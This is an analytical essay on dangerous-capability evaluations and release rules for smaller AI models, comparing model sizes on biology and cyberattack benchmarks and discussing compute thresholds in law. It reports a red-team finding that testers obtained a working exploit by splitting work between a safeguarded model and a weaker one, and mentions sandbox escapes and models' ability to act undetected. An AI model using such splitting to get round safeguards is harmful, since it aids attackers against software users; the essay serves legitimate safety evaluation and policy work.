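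In cybersecurity, the 120b was much further from the threshold. The specially trained version scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The researchers estimated that the 120b would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

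It was therefore reasonable to infer that the 20b was also below the threshold in both domains. In hacking, the two sizes may have been nearly equal, but the 120b was so far below the threshold that a slightly more capable 20b would have been below it too. In biology, the 120b was closer to the threshold, but the 20b knew much less. The inference is riskier when a small model keeps up with a large one that is only just below the threshold. A direct test could have ruled this out for the 20b with little effort.

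### METR's review and a dissenting estimate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the methods OpenAI used on gpt-oss-120b. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17. METR counted five of the six urgent ones as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed.

OpenAI only partly met METR's request for clear criteria for a High rating, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. It replied that it decides holistically, and later that it also had internal biology thresholds, fixed in advance, which it did not share. o3, the model gpt-oss was compared with, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests fixing failed protocols. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell how much the rating depended on ProtocolQA,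 or how far below the High threshold either model was.

The review had other limits. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate biology and publishes the result.

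One AI safety researcher thought OpenAI's testing was reasonably good but did not think it ruled out a High rating. The researcher put the chance that the 120b met the High threshold in biology at about 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. On those estimates, a model weaker than o3 could still meet the High threshold. The researcher estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but tentatively supported it because they expected it to save more lives than it took in the long run. Others were less worried, either because they thought the model did better on benchmarks than in real use or because laboratory work depends on manual skills that such tests don't measure.

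Doubt about the larger model carries over to the smaller one. If the order holds in biology, the 20b can be above the threshold only if the 120b is, so

$$P(\text{20b is High}) \le P(\text{120b is High}) \approx 25\%$$

Inferring the 20b's risk from the 120b's results gives an upper limit. The case that the 20b is safe is only as strong as the evidence about the 120b, plus any margin from the unmeasured gap between the two models.

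Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases, each adding little, could gradually reach a High or Critical level. The same objection applied to the staged release of GPT-2. Wallace and colleagues also thought even small open models might eventually reach High.

### Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025

Google's Flash models are faster and cheaper than its Pro models, and the company does not disclose the size of either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) states that Google could rely on Gemini 3 Pro's results because Flash was less capable than Pro and Pro had not reached any critical capability level.

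This was a fairly strong case, because Google had built Flash from Gemini 3 Pro only a month after releasing Pro, so the two shared much of their training. However, Flash scored slightly higher than even the later Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning about images (81.2% against 80.5%). It was far behind 3.1 Pro on most other benchmarks, including abstract puzzles (33.6% against 77.1%).

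The case for clearing Flash on Pro's results was weakest in cybersecurity, where Pro was already close to Google's critical level. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to warn that a model might reach that level before the next assessment. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Pro had reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity but not in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domain. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older version of Google's hacking benchmark, but completed none of the 13 in the newer version from start to finish. Given how close Pro was to the critical level, a separate hacking test of Flash would have been worthwhile, but Flash's model card reports none.

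### Flash overtakes Pro

According to the same report, Google runs the full tests on a new frontier model, and on later versions only if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It uses general benchmarks to help decide. The table shows how Google applied this rule to five Flash models, with dates from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

| Model | Date of card | Main basis for the decision | Compared with the reference model |
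|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | December 17, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro's results | less capable, according to Google |
| 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, plus extra hacking tests | ahead on 10 of 13 benchmark results |
| 3.6 Flash | July 21, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, plus extra hacking tests | ahead on all 10 benchmark results |
| 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | its own assessment | – |
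| 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash's results | newer, and better at software engineering |

By May, Google could no longer argue that Flash was simply the weaker model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows it behind 3.1 Pro on abstract puzzles, difficult academic questions and one test of long documents, but ahead on nearly everything else, including coding and computer use. Google instead wrote that 3.5 Flash excelled at coding and agentic work but had no material increase in the capabilities relevant to Google's safety framework. That claim needs evidence about each hazard the framework covers. Google supplied some by testing the model's hacking ability separately, because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold.

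The argument was weaker for 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports a score of 49% on long software projects, compared with 12% for 3.1 Pro. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, the scores were 63.9% and 42.6%. Machine learning research is one of the domains in Google's framework, so a 21-point gain seems clearly to be a material increase. Google may have meant that the model was still far below the threshold, which was probably true, but the rule for repeating an assessment depends on the increase.

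Part of the difficulty was that Google had no newer large model to test. Shao (2026) noted in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that Gemini 3.5 Pro was still unreleased in September. Clearing a smaller model on a larger model's results assumes that both belong to the same generation. Google was comparing new Flash models with a Pro model from February, and six months of training improvements can easily outweigh a difference in size tier.

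Google assessed the next model directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached none of the framework's capability levels but reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity and in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domain. In the CBRN domain, some experts got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios Google tested. Google placed the model below the critical level because the average results were modest and the experts had to steer it toward some of the details.

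Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that second alert threshold nine months earlier. Google had revised its framework in the meantime, so the two findings may not be strictly comparable. Still, a developer who had cleared 3.7 Flash on an older Pro model's results would have missed the warning. Google also found 3.7 Flash better than 3.1 Pro at situational awareness, which includes noticing that it is in a test, and about as good at acting undetected. But 3.7 Flash could not complete a research project from start to finish by itself. Because 3.7 Flash was an improved version of 3.6 Flash, this result supports Google's earlier decision on 3.6 Flash.

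Three weeks later Google used 3.7 Flash to clear its successor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes advances in software engineering and knowledge work but no material increase in capability in the framework's domains. This argument did not involve size. Google was inferring that a newer and generally better model was safe because the older one had been, so it could not rely on the usual inference from a stronger model to a weaker one. The older model had also reached two alert thresholds, which left little room for improvement. Google had responded to the cybersecurity alert for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash with additional tests and reported the results, but the 3.8 Flash card mentions only unspecified assessments.

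Repeating this kind of argument can hide a large change. On Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Flash scores rose from 58.0% with 3 Flash to 85.8% with 3.7 Flash, but the step from 3.5 to 3.6 was only 1.8 points. Google avoided this problem by keeping 3.1 Pro as a fixed reference in the earlier cases and then running new tests on 3.7 Flash.

The capability order of Google's newest models is even less clear. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced that model in October as Google's strongest, with particular strength in cybersecurity. The cheaper Gemini 4 Neon followed three weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon 61 points on an index of general ability and Carbon 60, but Neon ran at a higher effort setting, and the two tied at the same setting. Impress Watch's *「Gemini 4 Neon」公開 Carbonに次ぐ性能で他社最上位に迫る新モデル*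 (2026) ranks Neon second to Carbon. If a developer can't tell which of two models is more capable, it can't treat one's results as an upper bound for the other without comparing them on the hazard itself.

### When the inference is sound, and why it does not run in reverse

Clearing a smaller model on a larger model's results is most reliable when the two are from the same generation and had similar training, and when testers have pushed the larger one as hard as an attacker would. The larger model should also be well below the threshold, and the smaller one should do worse than it on at least a quick test of each hazard. The gpt-oss case met most of these conditions but lacked the quick test. Gemini 3 Flash met them fairly well outside cybersecurity. By the time of 3.6 Flash, the comparison with 3.1 Pro showed so much change that it had become a reason to test the new model.

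None of this helps when the largest model is above the threshold. Knowing that a smaller model is weaker does not reveal how much weaker it is. To conclude that the smaller one is safe, a developer has to show that the gap between them is larger than the amount by which the larger model exceeds the threshold:

$$c_L - c_S > c_L - T$$

This simplifies to *c*_S < *T*, the very thing the developer wanted to know.

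The gpt-oss scores on GPQA Diamond illustrate the problem, although that exam is not a test of danger. If the threshold were 73%, the 120b would be above it at about 80%, while the 20b would be below it without tools (71.5%) and above it with them (74.2%). OpenAI's later cybersecurity ratings were mixed. The smaller GPT-5.6 models got the same rating as the largest, but GPT-6 Sol got a lower rating than Astra.

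This inference applies only when the largest model is safe, and then there is no safety reason to withhold any size. It therefore doesn't support a developer that publishes its small models but withholds the largest because it is dangerous. If a quick test puts the small model above a threshold, however, the developer should assume that the larger ones are above it too, until tests show otherwise.

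## Finding and exploiting software flaws: small open models against Claude Mythos

When the largest model in a family is dangerous, a developer can show that a smaller one is safe only by measuring how much less capable it is. In cybersecurity, the measured gap depends on which part of an attack the test covers.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a class above Opus, and gave access only to partners who would use it to find and fix flaws in critical software. Anthropic described a "substantial leap" in cyber capability because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Within two days, the security company AISLE reported that much cheaper models, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters, had recognized one of the same flaws. The two results are compatible because recognizing a flaw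 is a different task from building an exploit, the code or input that uses the flaw to take control.

### Mythos 5 and Opus 5

Anthropic describes Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 and the new Opus 5 with safeguards switched off. The last column of the table comes from Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1.

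| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, took full control (targets) | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | – |
| Firefox 147, complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage operations | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | – |

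In OSS-Fuzz, a model gets an entry point into one of 228 open-source projects and no hint about where a flaw might be. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as the two Mythos models but took full control of far fewer programs.

The Firefox test starts later in the process. The model receives crashes that an earlier Claude model had found and has to turn one into a working exploit. Dividing complete exploits by the attempts that got at least partway gives the share that each model finished:

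$$\text{Opus 4.8: } \frac{22}{172} \approx 13\% \qquad \text{Opus 5: } \frac{131}{218} \approx 60\% \qquad \text{Mythos 5: } \frac{221}{225} \approx 98\%$$

Mythos 5 almost never got partway and then failed, while Opus 5 did so 40% of the time. Anthropic also takes their similar partial scores to suggest that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. That is doubtful for this test because the testers give the models the crashes.

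OSS-Fuzz is better evidence, but its scores may have a ceiling. The three newest models all scored between 78.7% and 80.0%, possibly because none of them could reach a flaw in the remaining targets. Models probably still had room to improve at finding flaws, because Anthropic reported in November that Mythos 5.2 was better at it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

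The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller gap when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. Opus 5 completed the attack on a weakly defended corporate network in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a similar network with basic defenses, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, though it averaged fewer steps. Only Mythos Preview has finished the third, an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once inside.

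The simulated networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Attacking them mostly requires persistence and known techniques, which may be why Opus 5 did better than expected from its exploit scores.

### Whether size or training explains the gap

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, doubts that Opus 5 belongs in the Mythos category and suspects that model size is a key reason. On this view, size helps more with the most complex and dangerous tasks than with everyday ones. This is consistent with a result from ExploitGym, where Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with two hours per flaw but fell behind with six.

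The comparison can't show whether model size explains the gap, because Anthropic deliberately did not train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 may trail Mythos 5 because it is smaller, because it had less relevant training, or both. Anthropic would have to give two models of different sizes the same training to separate these causes.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also withheld such training from Opus 4.8. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 therefore gives a cleaner view of how much general improvement can raise capability within one class, at least if the two are of similar size. Complete exploits on ExploitBench rose by 97 between these two generations, in about two months, while moving up a class from Opus 5 to Mythos 5 added only 33. In the Firefox test, the change of generation added 109 and the change of class added 90. Class mattered more than generation for taking full control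 in OSS-Fuzz (9 more targets from the change of class, against 4) and on CyScenarioBench, where the model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage operation against a simulated organization (13.3 points against 9.3).

By September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, from the smaller class, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in Opus 5.5's system card. Mowshowitz had predicted in July that keeping models Opus-sized and avoiding cyber training would not limit the danger for long. Opus 5.5 could be larger than Opus 5, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it costs 40% less to run on typical workloads, which makes a big increase in size less likely. If Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 on cyber tasks, differences in training probably explain part of the earlier gap. Otherwise, general progress alone closed it.

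The lower tiers also improved. Sonnet 5 scored 3.3% on what appears to be the same multi-stage test, and about three months later Sonnet 5.5 scored 46.1%, almost level with Mythos 5. Haiku 5.5 produced only 4 complete exploits in 410 attempts, but Opus 4.8, a higher-tier model, had produced only 2 about five months earlier.

Anthropic's own cyber thresholds did not separate Mythos from the rest either. The company put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers, for models that still need human input to complete large operations, though it said the model was getting closer to the higher one. (OpenAI's Critical rating, which has a different definition, did separate GPT-6 Astra from the smaller GPT-6 models.)

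### Eight cheaper models and a 17-year-old flaw

AISLE tested the claim that this work needs a model like Mythos, and Stanislav Fort describes the experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, which runs an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, so the company benefits if people believe the system around a model matters more than the model itself.

Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and built a working exploit for it without help. AISLE isolated the function containing the flaw, gave it to eight models, explained what it handled, and asked them to assess its security in a single reply, without tools. All eight found the flaw.

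The models performed differently on the other tasks. One used a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the related system OpenBSD, and AISLE graded the answers from A to F. Another used a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. AISLE later added a corrected version of the FreeBSD function, which a good model should recognize as safe.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Called fixed code safe | OpenBSD grade | Cleared harmless Java code |
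|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B | 3.6B | 0 of 3 | C | yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ | no |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32B | 32B | 2 of 3 | F | 3 of 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 5.1B | 3 of 3 | A+ | no |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671B | 37B | 0 of 3 | B− | yes |
| Kimi K2 | not given | not given | 0 of 3 | A− | yes |
| Codestral 2508 | not given | not given | 1 of 3 | D | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not given | not given | not tested | C+ | no |

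Fort concludes that capability in cybersecurity is "jagged", with no stable best model. The table supports this when models from different developers are compared. But these models can hardly all be called small, since DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The strongest result for small models is that three with 21 to 32 billion parameters recognized the FreeBSD flaw.

Within the gpt-oss family, the larger model mostly did better. The 120b recognized the fixed code every time and explained the OpenBSD flaw in full. The 20b did neither. It beat the 120b only on the Java program, which is weak evidence because the example is well known and probably appeared in many models' training data. OpenAI had cleared the 20b for cybersecurity based on the 120b's results, on the assumption that the smaller model would be no more capable, and most of AISLE's results fit that assumption.

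AISLE also told the models which protections FreeBSD lacked and asked how an attacker could use the flaw. Their answers were plausible, but nobody tested them. The full payload was more than three times larger than the flaw allowed, so Mythos split its attack across 15 requests. When AISLE described the size limit to the models, none suggested splitting the attack, though several proposed ways to make do with less space. Fort suggests that coming up with solutions like the split may be where Mythos really differs.

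### False alarms and the search for the right code

AISLE added the corrected function after an outside reader, Chase Brower, found that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in it. AISLE tested six models on it three times each, and 12 of the 18 answers were false alarms. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* raised this as a serious weakness. A model that reports flaws in nearly all code will also catch the real ones, so the perfect score on the original function is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

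Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one real flaw. A model that flags the flaw and two thirds of the sound functions produces about 6,700 warnings, and someone has to find the correct one. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a corrected function still resembles the faulty one and AISLE's prompt encouraged the models to look for problems. But even a 1% rate would give about 100 false alarms for the one real flaw.

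AISLE also did the searching for the models in its experiment, and some of its prompts hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that AISLE did not show that anyone could find the same flaws by running a cheap model on a large codebase. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan.

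*Needles and haystacks*, by the code-scanning company Semgrep, tested how much the search matters by giving models the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw instead of the single function. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the right function in 7 of 8 attempts, though only after correcting a wrong first answer. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2 of 8, and the best open model, Qwen 3.6-plus, in 1 of 8. When Semgrep supplied only the function, all three leading proprietary models in the test recognized the flaw. Searching an entire operating system would be harder still, because it contains much more code than one file. But size may not explain the whole difference between models, since GPT-5.4 was a leading model and did barely better than Qwen.

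Fort replies that a good system narrows the search before the model looks closely. Anthropic's own setup ranks files by how exposed they are to attack and then has the model examine them. With a cheap model, a company can afford to scan everything and use other software or a second model to filter out false alarms. AISLE later pointed to more than 200 published flaws it had found with widely available models or ones derived from open models.

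That record is good evidence that nobody needs Mythos to find serious flaws. It is weaker evidence about small models, because AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and built years of security expertise into the system around them. An attacker who downloads a 20B model doesn't get that system. However, the system is ordinary software that a capable group could build, so once a model is public, its developer can't assume that attackers will lack one.

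### Open models on short tasks and long attacks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap on full tasks instead of isolated functions, comparing two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. It uses 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and breaking encryption, along with simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

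| Open-weight model | Match on short tasks | Lag | Match on long attacks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI thinks the current figures may slightly overstate the lag, because it made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability.

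Both open models fell further behind on long attacks. The main test, a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this evidence as weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't carry out a long plan.

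These results concern leading open models, which aren't necessarily small, and AISI gives no parameter counts. Anthropic's scores are a more direct test of size tiers. Sonnet 5 reached 41% as many intermediate goals on ExploitBench as Opus 5, but it completed only a tenth as many multi-stage operations and produced no complete exploits. The smaller model fell further behind as the task got longer, as one would expect if errors add up over many steps.

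The lag may also grow again. AISI compared open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made unusually large jumps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Nobody seems to have measured how fast capability density is rising for exploit development, and the trend on exam questions can't replace that measurement.

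### What more computation and narrower training add

Users can raise a small model's score after its release by letting it work longer or try again. This suits hacking unusually well because it is easy to check whether an exploit gets into the program, so an attacker needs no expert to pick out the attempts that worked.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker with a small fixed budget could gain. The Princeton-led team used a 32B open model that solved 58% of a set of hacking puzzles in a single attempt. With eight hours of computing on an H100 chip, costing less than $36, they improved on that baseline by more than 40%:

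$$0.58 \times 1.4 \approx 0.81$$

The puzzles come from a competition for high school students, so the result doesn't show that $36 buys a similar gain on a modern browser. Returns also diminished as the team spent more.

The gain from extra attempts was largest where an attacker could start again from the same point, for instance when studying a copy of a program on their own computer. On a live network, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the defenders, so extra attempts help a small model more with developing an exploit in private than with carrying out an attack.

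Cheaper models let an attacker make more attempts. AISI estimates that one long run on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra runs are worth little if DeepSeek gets stuck at the same step every time. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on hacking challenges rose steadily with spending, whereas the strongest models came close to their best results on defensive investigations within about 20 tool calls. Additional computation helped attack more than defense in that comparison.

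Training on a specific task instead devotes more of a small model's limited capacity to one kind of work. An attacker loses nothing if a model specialized for hacking is worse at poetry or medicine. Wei and colleagues found that even a small amount of such training improved results on similar puzzles, but too much made the model's attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of repeating them. The gains from training and from repeated attempts therefore don't simply add up.

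### Which steps an attacker can skip

Model size matters least when someone has already isolated the faulty code and asks the model what is wrong with it. It matters more when the model has to search a file, dismiss false alarms or turn a crash into an exploit, and most when it has to combine exploits and other steps without help. A small model's weakness therefore gives less protection against attackers who need it for fewer of these steps.

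When a software company publishes a fix for a flaw, the changed lines show roughly where the flaw was, which spares an attacker much of the search. Many users take weeks to install the update. During that time, a model that can explain the flaw could help an attacker work faster, even if the model could never have found the flaw itself. The attacker still needs an exploit, and small models have been weakest at writing those, but a skilled person can correct the parts the model gets wrong.

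Defenders need fewer steps than attackers because they can fix a flaw without building an exploit. They also have the source code and know which parts matter. Fort argues that small models are already useful to defenders, provided that something filters out the false alarms. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 reflect a similar distinction. They allow anyone to search source code for flaws but block searches of compiled programs, which are usually all that outsiders have to study.

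An attacker can also divide the steps between models, which testing the weaker model alone would not reveal. External testers spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for publicly documented flaws from Fable 5.1, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5.1, and never got a complete one from that model alone. But Anthropic reports that in four sessions they got a working exploit by combining harmless-looking material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a less capable model.

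## Release rules: parameters, training compute or measured capability

A small open model can help with some steps of a cyberattack and be useless for others, and one Llama model can score far above experts on one biology test and far below them on another. A release rule has to turn mixed evidence like this into a decision. Parameter count and training compute are much easier to look up than capability, and governments have written both into law as ways to decide which models to examine more closely. None of the rules below makes size a condition for publishing a model.

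### What the legal thresholds trigger

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by parameter count. Such a model "contains at least tens of billions of parameters", is trained on broad data, works in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to do so. A model had to meet every condition, so an 8B model fell outside the definition however dangerous it was. The order also didn't say whether to count total or active parameters, so a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 20.9 billion in total and 3.6 billion active, might or might not have met the parameter condition.

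| Rule | Size measure | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | tens of billions of parameters in the definition; 10²⁶ operations for reporting | notifying the government, reporting how the weights are secured, sharing red-teaming results | revoked January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | these duties have applied since August 2, 2025 |
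| California's SB 53 (2025) | more than 10²⁶ operations | publishing a transparency report and reporting critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework | in force since January 1, 2026 |

The EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. Parameter count is one of them. The others are the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered users.

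California's SB 53 applies to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", counting the compute used for later fine-tuning. It doesn't give the state power to approve or block a release. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or recall a model, but a recall can't remove copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

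### Small models almost never reach a compute threshold

For small models, it hardly matters whether a rule uses training compute or size. Rearranging the usual formula gives the number of training tokens that a dense model would need to reach a threshold *C*:

$$D = \frac{C}{6N}$$

| Size | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 208 trillion | 2,083 trillion |
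| 30B | 56 trillion | 556 trillion |
| 70B | 24 trillion | 238 trillion |
| 405B | 4 trillion | 41 trillion |

Meta trained the 8B model of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, already an extreme amount for its size. An 8B model would need about 14 times as many tokens to reach the EU's training-compute threshold and 139 times as many to reach California's. In practice, both thresholds therefore exempt small models almost as reliably as a parameter limit would.

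The EU's compute threshold separates two Llama 3.1 models that scored two points apart on the WMDP biology questions. With 15 trillion training tokens each, the 70B model used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the 405B model about 3.6 × 10²⁵, so only the 405B model is above the threshold. That is acceptable if the threshold only decides which model gets more attention, but it would be a poor reason to publish one and withhold the other.

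### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for this limited purpose. Their main argument is that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, while capability tests need a finished or nearly finished model. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford the extra duties.

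They also argue that a compute limit is hard to get around, since a developer who trains with less compute will generally get a weaker model. A parameter limit is much easier to get around, because a developer can train a smaller model for longer to make up for its size. Parameter count is therefore not a good measure of danger, but it is a convenient label because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, whereas its training compute leaves no reliable trace in the weights.

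Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and say that even under their own proposal it generally shouldn't determine which safeguards a model needs. Regulators could still require precautions based on compute alone, provided that developers can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold for decisions about release. Compute thresholds identify models for scrutiny, capability thresholds trigger extra safety measures before a risky activity goes ahead, and risk thresholds state how much expected harm is acceptable. Other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

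A risk threshold would be the most principled basis for a release rule, but nobody can yet measure AI risk that finely. Suppose a government decided that publishing a model must not add more than 100 expected deaths a year, and that the main danger was a pandemic killing 30 million people. The model could then raise the annual probability of such a pandemic by at most

$$\frac{100}{30{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000033$$

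or about one in 300,000. No exam score or laboratory trial can distinguish that from zero. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help decide where capability thresholds should lie, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

### Hooker's objection and post-training

The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker is more critical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the thresholds governments have chosen will probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the thresholds are for, and that rising efficiency weakens them gradually, which leaves time to adjust them.

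The reply is right about the purpose but optimistic about the time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 6} \approx 1.3 \text{ years}$$

so a model just above California's threshold would have an equally capable successor at the EU's lower one about 15 months later. Parameter limits go out of date even faster, and legislation takes years to revise.

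Post-training is a bigger problem for both measures. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained strong hacking skills in August 2026 without any new pretraining. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had the model practice finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. A parameter limit would treat the two models as identical, and so would a compute threshold that counted only pretraining, which is how Heim and Koessler would measure compute.

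They had reasons for leaving post-training out. It usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Counting it would also mean measuring again every time someone fine-tuned a model. But the proportions have changed. Reflection AI pretrained its open-weight Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens with 23.4 billion active parameters, which comes to

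$$6 \times (23.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (23.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or a third of the EU's threshold. It then ran reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model practices tasks and learns from the results, on 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks. Each chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at a common training precision. At just a tenth of that speed, the run would have taken about 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as pretraining.

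On these assumptions, Beam's total is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, and slightly higher chip utilization would put it above. The AI Act's recitals do count compute used to improve a model after pretraining, so the EU has the better rule here, even if it is harder to apply.

Compute can still serve as a filter, but a second criterion is needed to catch small or heavily post-trained models. Under Annex XIII, the Commission can designate a model on the basis of its test results. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It also covers a model trained with less compute if that model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or to match an earlier model that Meta found dangerous without safeguards.

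### Testing weights that anyone can modify

Misuse testing matters especially for open weights, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses. Under a capability rule, the developer has to test the model that an attacker could make from those weights, which means removing the refusals, training the model further in the hazardous domain, and giving it tools and many attempts. Each size needs this testing unless a thoroughly tested larger model from the same generation is well below the threshold.

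Meta's framework, last revised on April 7, 2026, requires much of this. The company typically rates a model before adding safeguards. If it is considering an open release, it also trains the model in the relevant domain to estimate the most capability an attacker could get from it. It compares the results with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies', and assumes that attackers can keep training an open model.

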